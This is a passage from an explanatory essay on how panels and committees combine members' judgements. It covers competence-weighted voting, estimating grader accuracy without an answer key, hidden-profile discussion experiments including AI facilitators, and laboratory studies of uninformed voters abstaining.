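| 0.4 | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A coin-tosser gets a weight of zero, so the panel of three good judges and two coin-tossers is again right 89.6 per cent of the time. Members who are usually wrong get a negative weight, because their votes are usually right when reversed.

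Suppose two members with a competence of 0.6 join the three at 0.8. If the three split 2 to 1, their weighted votes give one side a lead of 1.39. The newcomers' votes total only 0.81, so they cannot overturn that lead, and the panel's accuracy stays at 89.6 per cent. Four such newcomers would have a total of 1.62 and could overturn the split if they all agreed, but this would raise accuracy only to 89.9 per cent. If all seven votes counted equally, accuracy would fall to 86.1 per cent.

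Weak members are more useful when the strong ones are evenly divided. In Shapley and Grofman's panel, two members are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. They calculate that with the best weights the panel is right 92.7 per cent of the time, more often than either strong member alone. Under these weights, the two strong members decide unless they disagree, in which case the other three break the tie.

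The weights need not be exact. In this example, giving the strong members 0.26 each and the weak ones 0.16 each produces the same decision as the formula for every pattern of votes. But a small difference in competence can sometimes change the best rule. For three members with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to let the third decide alone. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the best rule is a simple majority. A member's weight depends only on that member's own competence, but their power to change the result also depends on the other members' weights.

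*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) examines how often a panel's best rule is to follow its single best expert and how often it is to take a simple majority vote. Under some assumptions about how expertise varies within a panel, the expert rule is far more likely to be optimal, especially on large panels. But a rule that is optimal more often can still be less accurate on average, so this does not make the expert rule the safer choice.

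If one answer is more likely beforehand, the panel should add the logarithm of that answer's odds to its side. When four in five drugs deserve approval, this adds log 4, or 1.39, to the yes side, as much as one more vote from a member with a competence of 0.8. The panel should add it only once. In the earlier example, two members each had a signal of strength 0.7 against a drug but would have voted yes because of the general record. If they vote on their signals and the panel then adds the record, the no side totals 1.69 and the yes side 1.39, so the panel correctly rejects the drug.

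Optimal weights also remove the reason for strategic abstention. *Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) cites work showing that members have no incentive to vote against their own evidence when the panel uses the best possible voting rule and everyone wants the right answer. A poorly informed member can then vote without the risk of overriding stronger evidence.

All this assumes that members' errors are independent. Suppose that two members with a competence of 0.8 always give the same report, and a third member with a competence of 0.9 works independently. The formula gives the pair a combined weight of 2.77 and the third member a weight of 2.20, so the pair always decides and the panel is right 80 per cent of the time. If the pair's report were counted only once, the third member would decide and the panel would be right 90 per cent of the time. *A Law of Large Numbers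 for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) gives an extreme case in which everyone votes for the right candidate with probability p and otherwise everyone votes for the wrong one. Weights cannot help there, and the group is right with probability p however many people vote.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

An organisation can use these weights only if it knows how competent its members are, and it often has no answer key against which to count their mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the right answers and each person's error rates at the same time. For graders who pass or fail many items, it works as follows:

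1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with the provisional answers, and estimate how often the grader fails good items and how often the grader passes bad ones.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability that each item deserves a pass. Verdicts from more accurate graders now count for more.
4. Estimate the error rates again from these probabilities. An item with a 70 per cent chance of deserving a pass counts as 0.7 of a good item and 0.3 of a bad one.
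5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

If graders' errors are independent, their accuracy can be measured from agreement alone, because accurate graders agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose graders A, B and C have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the same for good items as for bad ones. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A and C agree 58 per cent of the time, and B and C 56 per cent.

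Someone who saw only these three percentages could work out each grader's competence, p. For any two graders, doubling their agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their values of 2p − 1. This product is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64. This is the square of 2p − 1 for A, so A's competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C.

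Dawid and Skene's procedure reaches such figures over several rounds. The first round compares each grader with the majority and estimates accuracies of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70 for A, B and C. This overestimates C's accuracy, partly because C's own votes help to form the majority. The next round gives 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63, and with enough items, further rounds approach the true values. A then has more weight than B and C combined, so A's verdict stands even if both disagree. The weighted panel is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for a simple majority.

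Estimating two error rates for each grader also shows whether a grader's fails are stronger evidence than their passes, which a single competence figure would hide. Suppose a lenient grader passes 95 per cent of good answers and 60 per cent of bad ones. A pass from this grader is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the answer is good by only 1.6, but a fail multiplies the odds that it is bad by 8.

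The method can go badly wrong when graders share mistakes. Suppose A still has a competence of 0.9, but B and C both copy one source with a competence of 0.6. B and C agree with each other every time, and each agrees with A 58 per cent of the time. The calculation then gives B and C a competence of 1 and A a competence of 0.58. The panel would follow B and C and be right 60 per cent of the time, although A alone is right 90 per cent.

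Agreement rates also cannot be used to tell whether graders are mostly right or mostly wrong. Graders with competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often as those with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Estimating competence from agreement therefore requires assuming that the graders are, on the whole, more often right than wrong. It also requires at least three graders, because two graders have only one agreement rate between them, which is not enough to determine two competences.

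Baharad and colleagues study a simpler version with one competence figure per voter. They assume that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, and that each voter's competence stays the same from case to case. The procedure can settle on figures that are better than any close to them but not the best overall. If it starts by assuming that every voter is right half the time, it never changes that estimate. With sensible starting values, it usually found the best figures in simulations, and with long enough voting records it came close to perfect accuracy in conditions where a simple majority was right about 70 per cent of the time. A panel that grades thousands of similar answers could supply such records, but a safety board that makes a few very different decisions a year could not.

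Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared the Dawid-Skene method with majority voting on simulated graders. Each of the 60 runs had 1,500 items and twelve graders. Five graders were experts with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five were mediocre, at 0.58 to 0.72, and two were at or below chance, at 0.35 to 0.50. Each item received three, five or seven votes. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. Without the two worst graders, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. When graders were more likely to miss a correct match than to accept a false one, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

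A simpler weighting rule, which a company had used in practice, did little better than majority voting. Each grader started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the group's verdict and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agreed more often than not gradually reached the maximum, so experts and mediocre graders typically ended with the same weight. With three votes per item, even the worst graders ended close to the maximum. Rewarding graders for agreeing with the group is therefore a poor substitute for estimating how accurate they are.

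This is good evidence that the choice of method matters when graders differ a lot in skill. But Beskorovainyi generated the graders' errors independently, as the Dawid-Skene method assumes. If real graders are misled by the same cue, the advantage could shrink or reverse.

### What weakly informed members still know

The case for abstaining is clearest when some people know the answer and the rest know nothing. McMurray objects that most people are in between, and that ignoring those who know a little can waste information. In McMurray's model of an election, each voter has a signal about which policy is better, ranging from worthless to perfect. Voters know how strong their own signals are, and all want the better policy to win.

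The least informed still do best to abstain, for Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reason. But people with moderate knowledge should keep voting, however many better informed people are in the electorate. A voter whose vote decides the outcome has some reason to suspect that it is mistaken, because the other votes are more likely to favour the right answer. This reason gets stronger as the electorate grows, but only up to a point, because a lead of one or two votes is weaker evidence in a larger electorate. In McMurray's simple examples, 50 to 60 per cent of people vote, including some with below-average expertise.

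This level of participation also gives the electorate its best chance of choosing the better policy when all votes count equally. Barring weakly informed people who would choose to vote therefore loses information. Compelling everyone to vote also loses information, because voting then no longer indicates that a person has fairly good evidence. Even voluntary abstention leaves the abstainers' weak signals unused, whereas weighting votes optimally would use them.

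Shapley and Grofman's panel shows how much accuracy a small group can lose by excluding members. If the organisation dismisses the three members with a competence of 0.6 and tosses a coin when the other two disagree, it is right 90 per cent of the time. That is better than giving all five equal votes, but worse than weighting their votes properly. In a panel with three members at 0.8 and two at 0.6, however, dismissing the weaker two does not reduce accuracy, because their votes could never justify overruling a majority of the other three.

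McMurray also notes that people in a small electorate can reasonably expect to be among its best informed members. A patient representative on a committee of thirteen has less reason to abstain than a similarly informed citizen in a national referendum, unless the other twelve clearly know more about the case. The representative may also know something that nobody else does, such as why patients dropped out of a trial. If the representative were usually wrong about drugs, it would be correct to give their vote little weight, but a yes or no vote of any weight would not tell the other members why the patients left.

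## The view that discussion can inform the uninformed

The fourth view is that boards should rely on discussion, because an uninformed member who hears the evidence and understands it is no longer uninformed. For example, a patient representative who knows why people dropped out of a trial can tell the other members before anyone votes. Experiments support this view when each member has one simple thing to report, but groups often fail to bring out the facts that matter when each member holds many.

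### What a panel gains by talking

The panel of three good judges and two coin-tossers is right 82.4 per cent of the time if everyone votes without talking. If the three judges first report their signals, all five members can vote for the answer that most of the signals favour, and the panel is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The panel would do equally well if the two coin-tossers abstained, but they would have to realise how little they knew.

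Talking helps more when signals differ in strength. Three members with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are right 79.2 per cent of the time by majority vote. If they can explain their evidence well enough to show how strong it is, the two weaker members will defer to the first and the panel will be right 90 per cent of the time. Weighting the votes optimally would give the same result, but the organisation would need to know each member's competence in advance.

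Discussion can also change votes when every member would otherwise vote the wrong way. For example, the two members who each had a separate signal against a drug would both have approved it if they had not compared those signals.

Members who all want the right answer also have good reason to be honest. If they would all make the same choice given the same evidence, a member who hides or misreports what they know only makes a mistake more likely. This argument is weaker when members have different standards, because someone who would approve a drug on less evidence than the others might withhold a worrying fact.

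### Unanimity with and without discussion

Without discussion, even well-informed members can have reason to vote against their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer examined juries that can convict only if they are unanimous. Any juror can block a conviction under this rule, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If the others are voting on their evidence, their agreement is a strong sign of guilt, and a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence may therefore vote to convict.

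The same thing can happen on a panel of three that approves a drug only if all three members vote yes. Suppose half of all drugs deserve approval and each member has a signal of strength 0.8. A member with a negative signal can change the result only if the other two vote yes. If those two are following their signals, their yes votes mean that the panel has two positive signals and one negative. The drug then has an 80 per cent chance of deserving approval, so the member should vote yes.

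If everyone with a negative signal did this, however, the votes would carry no information and each member would do better to follow their own signal again. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, members with negative signals vote yes with some probability s. Each member then votes yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2s if the drug is good and 0.2 + 0.8s if it is bad. The two colleagues' yes votes must exactly offset the member's own signal, which favours rejection by 4 to 1:

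((0.8 + 0.2s) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8s))² = 4

The solution is s = 2/7, or about 0.29. The panel approves 7.9 per cent of bad drugs, compared with 0.8 per cent if all members followed their signals. It also rejects 37 per cent of good ones, and is right 77.6 per cent of the time overall. With twelve members, s rises to 0.81 and the panel approves 13.9 per cent of bad drugs, even though a unanimous vote then requires more people to agree.

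If the three members first show one another their signals, they can all vote according to how the signals split. The panel is then right 89.6 per cent of the time, whether it needs a majority or unanimity. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) made a similar argument in reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer. It identified general conditions under which limited communication gives jurors reason to vote honestly and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The same holds if a split jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal, because a vote to acquit can then also complete a unanimous verdict.

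Laboratory groups behave partly as these models predict. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a task like a jury's, with or without discussion before the vote. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but group decisions less well.

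Goeree and Yariv ran a larger test of free discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine had to work out which of two jars had been picked. Each player privately saw one ball from the jar, and its colour indicated the right jar seven times in ten. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and the experimenters varied whether players had common or conflicting interests. The three rules led to clearly different results when players could not communicate, much as theory predicts. Letting players exchange messages before voting reduced these differences, and groups did better under every rule. Players mostly wrote to the whole group and told the truth about their ball.

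A group that pools nine such signals can be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a player alone. This is strong evidence that people will share what they know when sharing is easy. But a coloured ball takes one word to report, everyone knows how reliable it is, and no player has to choose which fact to mention. A drug committee, by contrast, may have hundreds of pages to discuss in a day.

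### The hidden profile

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups can choose badly after discussion when their members know different facts. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, only 18 per cent did, although each group still had all the facts between them.

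In a *hidden profile*, members can find the right answer only by combining facts that only one of them knows. Suppose three members of a drug panel all know the same four points in favour of approval, and each also knows two points against it that nobody else knows. All ten points are equally important.

| | Points for approval | Points against | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 4 (shared) | 2 (only A knows) | approval |
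| Member B | 4 (shared) | 2 (only B knows) | approval |
| Member C | 4 (shared) | 2 (only C knows) | approval |
| Panel together | 4 | 6 | rejection |

A vote without discussion would be 3 to 0 for approval. Weighting the votes would not change that, nor would asking the least informed to abstain, since all three members are equally well informed. Adding members with the same kind of information would only enlarge the majority. Of the four remedies, only discussion could give the panel the right answer.

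But the discussion has to be fairly thorough. If each member mentions only one of their two points against, everyone ends up knowing four points on each side. A member needs to hear at least three of the four points against that the other two hold before they have more reasons to reject than to approve.

Experimenters create hidden profiles deliberately, so their results do not show how often real boards face them. A board can ignore facts that only one member knows and still be right if those facts support the same conclusion as the shared ones. Members of FDA committees all receive the same briefing documents, so a hidden profile there would probably depend on what each specialist notices in them that the others miss. A statistician might see that a trial's analysis was unsound, and a cardiologist might see that a side effect was more serious than it looked.

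### How much groups leave out

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions.

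Stasser and Titus pointed out that part of the explanation is probability. If three people know a fact, any of the three might mention it. Suppose each member of the drug panel has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any point they know. All three will omit a shared point 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it comes up 66 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a point that only one member knows.

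That rate is realistic. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups without help brought up an average of 1.7 (28 per cent) of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew.

Here is what the drug panel's discussion would contain on average at three rates of sharing, if members choose what to mention independently:

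| Chance that a member mentions a point they know | Points for approval mentioned | Points against mentioned | Chance that a given member learns enough to favour rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 60% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 48% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 95% |

At the lowest rate of sharing, an uninformed member who arrives knowing none of the ten points will on average hear more points for approval than against, and will probably join the rest in voting for the wrong answer. The points against outnumber those in favour only if members mention more than about 63 per cent of what they know. Discussion informs the newcomer, but the evidence they hear leans towards what everyone else already knew.

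Larger groups make the sampling problem worse. If six members each mention 30 per cent of what they know, a point they all know has an 88 per cent chance of coming up, but a point only one of them knows still has a 30 per cent chance. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reviews studies in which groups of up to eight people typically talked for longer than groups of three and spent a greater proportion of the discussion on shared facts. The larger groups did not necessarily bring up more unshared facts or make better decisions.

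### Why hearing the facts may not be enough

Probability cannot be the whole explanation, because people often miss the right answer even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants some information about job candidates, then a written record of a group discussion that included all the information. The participants worked alone, so no group could pressure them or settle on an answer too soon, but they still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt argue that this happens because people judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they have already formed.

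In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt estimated how often groups would solve hidden profiles if nothing went wrong in the discussion. They concluded that groups would still sometimes fail. In their view, the main fault in real discussions is that members exchange too little information, not that they select it in a biased way.

Members may also hold back facts that only they know, because nobody else can confirm them and the speaker risks looking mistaken. In experiments by Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues, people rated themselves and their partners as more competent when they discussed facts they both knew. Members also repeat shared facts more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people do not correct for this, so a fact that three colleagues mention can seem like three pieces of evidence.

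Another explanation is that people forget things. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a hidden profile experiment in which participants had the same aims and earned money for good choices, yet groups still chose an inferior option most of the time. The researchers attributed this mainly to errors of memory. If someone misremembers a shared fact, the others can correct it, but nobody can correct a mistake about a fact that only one person has seen. Since the shared facts favour the wrong answer, these corrections make the group more likely to choose it. Members who have their papers in front of them, as they normally would on a real committee, should make fewer of these errors.

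Groups of AI language models fail in similar ways, according to *Consilience* (2026). *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested groups only on problems that a single model could solve when it had all the facts, so difficulty alone could not explain a group's failure. The models presumably do not fear embarrassment, which suggests that groups can fail this way without social caution. But the models learn from human writing and might reproduce human habits of conversation, so this is fairly weak evidence about why people fail.

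### Remedies

One way researchers have tried to get groups to share and use more of what they know is to make it clear who knows what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave each member of a group extra clues about one suspect in a murder mystery. When the whole group knew which member had extra clues about which suspect, members discussed more of those clues and more often named the right suspect. Warning members privately that they would have extra clues had little effect. A board could easily do something similar by announcing at the start which part of the evidence each specialist has studied.

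It also helps if members think there is a right answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. When members held important clues separately, about two thirds of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer named the right suspect, compared with about a third of the groups that believed they did not. This is one of the largest effects in the field, but safety boards and drug committees may find it hard to use because they often lack enough evidence to be sure.

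Members can also wait before saying which option they prefer. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people who learned their colleagues' preferences first paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse choices. A chair could prevent this by asking for facts before opinions. The FDA's simultaneous voting does not prevent this, since members may reveal their preferences during the debate.

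Discussion seems to be especially useful when members really disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favourites found the best candidate significantly more often, even when all of those favourites were wrong, and more often still when one member favoured the best candidate from the start. People who disagree have to give reasons, and those reasons are likely to include facts that the others lack.

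If members agree from the start, a chair can ask one of them to argue the other side. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer.

Two recent experiments on facilitators had different results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a human or an AI facilitator who knew none of the facts. The AI facilitator, the language model GPT-4o, got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more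 information. But none of the three kinds of help significantly improved the final choice. That fits the calculation for the drug panel, where raising the rate of sharing from 30 to 40 per cent would raise a member's chance of learning enough to favour rejection only from 8 to 18 per cent.

Córdova and colleagues had more success with 138 groups of three. Their AI facilitator, which used the newer model GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not have the right answer either. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without the facilitator and 56.5 per cent of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to members privately.

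Some of that gain may reflect more agreement within groups rather than better judgement of the candidates. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to be unanimous. If two members were already right, persuading the third would have raised the score without changing the majority's choice. The facilitator that wrote to members privately did not significantly increase the number of unshared facts they revealed about the best candidate, yet it improved the score as much as the one that wrote to everyone.

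The groups also started from different positions. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, every member saw facts that favoured the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one member usually had reason to argue for the right one. The newer model and the smaller groups may also have helped, but a weak AI model cannot fully explain the earlier result, because human facilitators did not improve the choice either. If the starting positions explain the difference, a facilitator will most help a board whose members already disagree, and least help one whose members arrive with the same wrong answer.

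## Whether uninformed members abstain when they can

Even after a discussion, some members may know nothing that helps with the case. According to the theory of the swing voter's curse, they should usually abstain if their colleagues know more. In one experiment about nine in ten uninformed members abstained, but in another most voted. The two research teams made information available on very different terms, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

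### When knowledge is free and certain

Battaglini and colleagues tested their predictions on 56 students at Princeton. In each round, groups of seven had to say which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Each jar held six white balls and two coloured ones, which were red in one jar and yellow in the other. Each student privately saw one ball from the picked jar, and only a coloured ball identified the jar. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, without talking. All seven earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted. In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for the first jar, which is answer A in the table.

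Students who saw a coloured ball voted for the right jar every time. This is what the others did, with the predictions in brackets:

| Odds in favour of A | Biased votes for A | Voted for A | Voted for B | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | under 1% (0%) | 8% (0%) | 91% (100%) |
| Even | 2 | 6% (0%) | 43% (36%) | 51% (64%) |
| Even | 4 | 4% (0%) | 77% (76%) | 19% (24%) |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 20% (0%) | 7% (0%) | 73% (100%) |
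| 5 to 4 | 2 | 6% (0%) | 30% (33%) | 63% (67%) |
| 5 to 4 | 4 | 4% (0%) | 58% (73%) | 38% (27%) |

Abstaining is easy for uninformed members when both answers look equally likely, but harder when the odds favour A by 5 to 4, because they then have a reason to prefer A. If they all voted for A, the group would be right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent if they all abstained. One in five voted for A anyway, though they did so less often as the rounds went on. When there were biased votes for A, many uninformed members voted for B despite having reason to think it less likely, so they were not simply voting for the likelier answer.

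A few guesses by uninformed members were enough to lead groups to wrong decisions. If exactly one member knows the answer and there are no biased votes, the group should never be wrong, but such groups were right 87.5 per cent of the time at even odds and 75 per cent at odds of 5 to 4.

In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007) repeated the experiment with groups of 17 or 21 students and zero, six or twelve biased votes. Without biased votes, 83 to 88 per cent of uninformed members abstained. With six biased votes, 35 to 55 per cent of them voted for B, slightly more than predicted. With twelve, 48 to 76 per cent voted for B, fewer than predicted, and 10 to 21 per cent voted for A, which could only help the biased side.

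These mistakes mattered a good deal when B was the right answer. In those rounds, according to Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey's (2008) correction of their earlier figures in *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, groups were right 97 per cent of the time with no biased votes, 89 per cent with six and 53 per cent with twelve. Theory predicted 98 per cent even with twelve.

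The drop occurs because A and B end up with about the same number of votes. In a group of 21, about five members know that B is right and sixteen know nothing. At odds of 5 to 4, the sixteen cast about ten votes for B and three for A. B therefore gets about fifteen votes, and so does A once the computer adds its twelve. The students leaned the right way, but not far enough to outweigh the computer's votes. There were only 16 rounds of this kind, so the 53 per cent is a rough figure.

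### When members must pay for a weak signal

In *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2017), 266 students in Mexico City worked in groups of three or seven for about 25 rounds. Nobody started with any evidence, but each member could buy a signal that was right two times in three, at a random price of up to 100 points. If the group chose the right jar, every member received 1,000 points, worth about 67 US cents.

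A person deciding alone should always buy a signal at these prices, because it raises the chance of being right from one half to two thirds, which is worth 167 points. In a group, members have a reason to *free-ride*, letting others pay for signals that benefit everyone. If the other two members of a group of three have bought signals and vote according to them, a third signal matters only when those two disagree. That happens four times in nine, so the third signal is worth only 74 points to its buyer. If six colleagues have bought signals, a seventh is worth 37 points.

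Under majority rule, the groups did poorly:

| | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Members who bought a signal | 33% | 33% |
| Uninformed members who voted | 76% | 61% |
| Groups that were right | 60% | 63% |
| Accuracy of one member who follows a signal | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy if every member bought and followed a signal | 74% | 83% |

Theory predicts that all the uninformed members would abstain, but most of them voted. The groups were right less often than they could have been, by a margin too large to be chance. They were also right less often than one member with a signal would have been, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

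If a third of members buy signals and everyone else abstains instead of guessing, a group of three will be right 62 per cent of the time and a group of seven 69 per cent. Abstention would therefore have raised the small groups' accuracy by only about two percentage points, and the shortage of signals accounted for most of their lost accuracy. Guessing reduced accuracy more in the larger groups, probably because they had more signals for the guesses to outweigh.

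Other groups could overturn the status quo only if every vote cast was against it. Among uninformed members, 29 per cent voted for the status quo in groups of three and 20 per cent in groups of seven. Only 27 per cent of members bought signals under this rule, and groups of both sizes were right 56 per cent of the time.

### Hunches and other explanations

Elbittar and colleagues think that many of their subjects acted on hunches. In their model, some people feel fairly sure of the answer in each round without any evidence, and the answer they favour changes from round to round.

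For example, someone might feel 75 per cent sure that the jar is the red one. If they then saw a signal that pointed to the blue jar and was right two times in three, they would still be 60 per cent sure of red (0.75 × 1/3 against 0.25 × 2/3). They would vote for red whatever the signal showed, so it is not worth buying at any price. A colleague's vote for blue gives them no reason to abstain, since it rests on the same kind of weak signal. But at Princeton a coloured ball proved which jar it was, so even someone with a strong hunch had a good reason to leave the decision to anyone who had seen one.

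In three of the four versions of the experiment, the model fits best if about 40 per cent of subjects follow hunches, which were right about half the time. This also suggests that charging for information changes who ends up uninformed. If 40 per cent of people follow hunches and never buy a signal, and the others buy one 55 per cent of the time, a third of all members will buy one, as they did in Mexico City. Hunch-followers will then make up 60 per cent of those without a signal. At Princeton, subjects were uninformed by chance, so there was no such selection.

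The best argument for hunches is that the students who voted without information were also the ones who seldom bought any. Elbittar and colleagues considered several other explanations, and most of them cover only half of this pattern:

- People might overlook the fact that their colleagues' votes contain information. They would then see no harm in guessing, but they would also overrate the value of their own signal, and about 76 per cent of them should buy one.
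- People who especially dislike losses might refuse to pay for a signal that could turn out to be useless. That gives them no reason to vote without it.
- Random mistakes would have to be very common to produce so many uninformed votes. Yet under majority rule, students who bought a signal followed it at least 93 per cent of the time.
- People who enjoy being on the winning side would have an extra reason to buy a signal, since it would help them to pick the winner.

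Elbittar and colleagues developed their model after seeing these results, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For groups of seven under unanimity, the model's best estimate of the share of hunch-followers was only 10 per cent. Their experiment also differed from the Princeton one in both the price and the reliability of information, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered more.

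### Making everyone vote

Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, found that letting people abstain can backfire when information is costly, even if uninformed votes do harm. In their experiment, 220 students in Cologne played thirty rounds in which they could abstain and thirty in which they had to vote. Members could pay 25 points for a signal that was right three times in four, and each received 200 points if the group was right.

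| | Three members, free to abstain | Three members, must vote | Seven members, free to abstain | Seven members, must vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who bought a signal | 35% | 47% | 27% | 38% |
| Groups that were right | 62.0% | 68.8% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| Groups that would have been right without the uninformed votes | 65.4% | 72.5% | 74.4% | 78.4% |

Having to vote gives people a reason to become informed. Suppose a member of a group of three knows that one colleague has bought a signal and the other has not. If abstention is allowed and both uninformed members abstain, the group is right 75 per cent of the time. If the member bought a second signal, accuracy would not improve, because the signal would either agree with the first or produce a tie. If everyone has to vote and the two uninformed members guess, the group is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. A second signal would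 then raise accuracy to 75 per cent, and that gain is worth exactly 25 points to the buyer, the price of the signal.

Compulsory voting clearly improved decisions only in groups of three. In groups of seven, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The last row of the table suggests that the larger groups would have been right 74.4 per cent of the time if members had been free to abstain and had used that freedom properly, compared with 69.0 per cent when everyone had to vote. But about 40 per cent of uninformed members voted even when they could abstain. In groups of seven, these votes turned a right result into a wrong one in 12.1 per cent of rounds and a wrong result into a right one in only 3.3 per cent.

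More than half of the students cast an uninformed vote at some point, and uninformed voting did not decline steadily with practice. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some students did not see how a guess could hurt, while others may have wanted to hide their ignorance. The experimenters announced how many votes each answer had received, so students could tell when somebody had abstained. A student might have worried that abstaining would look like not contributing and lead the others to stop buying signals too. The experiment could not separate these motives.

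Whether a board should discourage abstention therefore depends on when its members decide how much to prepare. Members who know beforehand that they must vote may read more of the file, but forcing a vote from someone who has arrived unprepared can only add noise.

### An explicit "no opinion" option

Some people may vote because abstaining feels like a failure to do their job. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro tested whether a more respectable way of not choosing would help. They gave students in Sydney a paper ballot, which in some sessions included an option to support neither answer. In each group of six, three members received a free hint that was right nine times in ten, and the other three received a sheet that read "No Hint". Everyone knew the arrangement. Each student voted once and in secret, at a cost of 20 cents, and earned $15 if the group was right and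 $5 if it was wrong. In half of the sessions, anyone who abstained paid a $5 penalty.

These are the choices of the students without a hint:

| | No penalty, ordinary ballot | No penalty, "no opinion" option | Penalty, ordinary ballot | Penalty, "no opinion" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for an answer | 55% | 33% | 86% | 58% |
| Chose "no opinion" | not available | 21% | not available | 39% |
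| Abstained | 45% | 45% | 0% | 3% |
| Handed in an invalid ballot | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

When abstaining carried a penalty, the new option clearly reduced guessing. It also eliminated invalid ballots, which five students had cast to avoid choosing. Without a penalty, guessing fell from 55 to 33 per cent, but with only 33 uninformed students in each version, the drop could be due to chance. The share who abstained did not change, so those who took the new option seem to be people who would otherwise have guessed.

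Ambrus and colleagues estimate that about 45 per cent of people feel obliged to vote for one of the answers, even when the ballot offers other options. About 15 per cent feel obliged to take part but are content to choose "no opinion". The remaining 40 per cent are willing to abstain, and some of them would also hand in an invalid ballot. These estimates are based on 137 choices and assume that people never choose an option they dislike.

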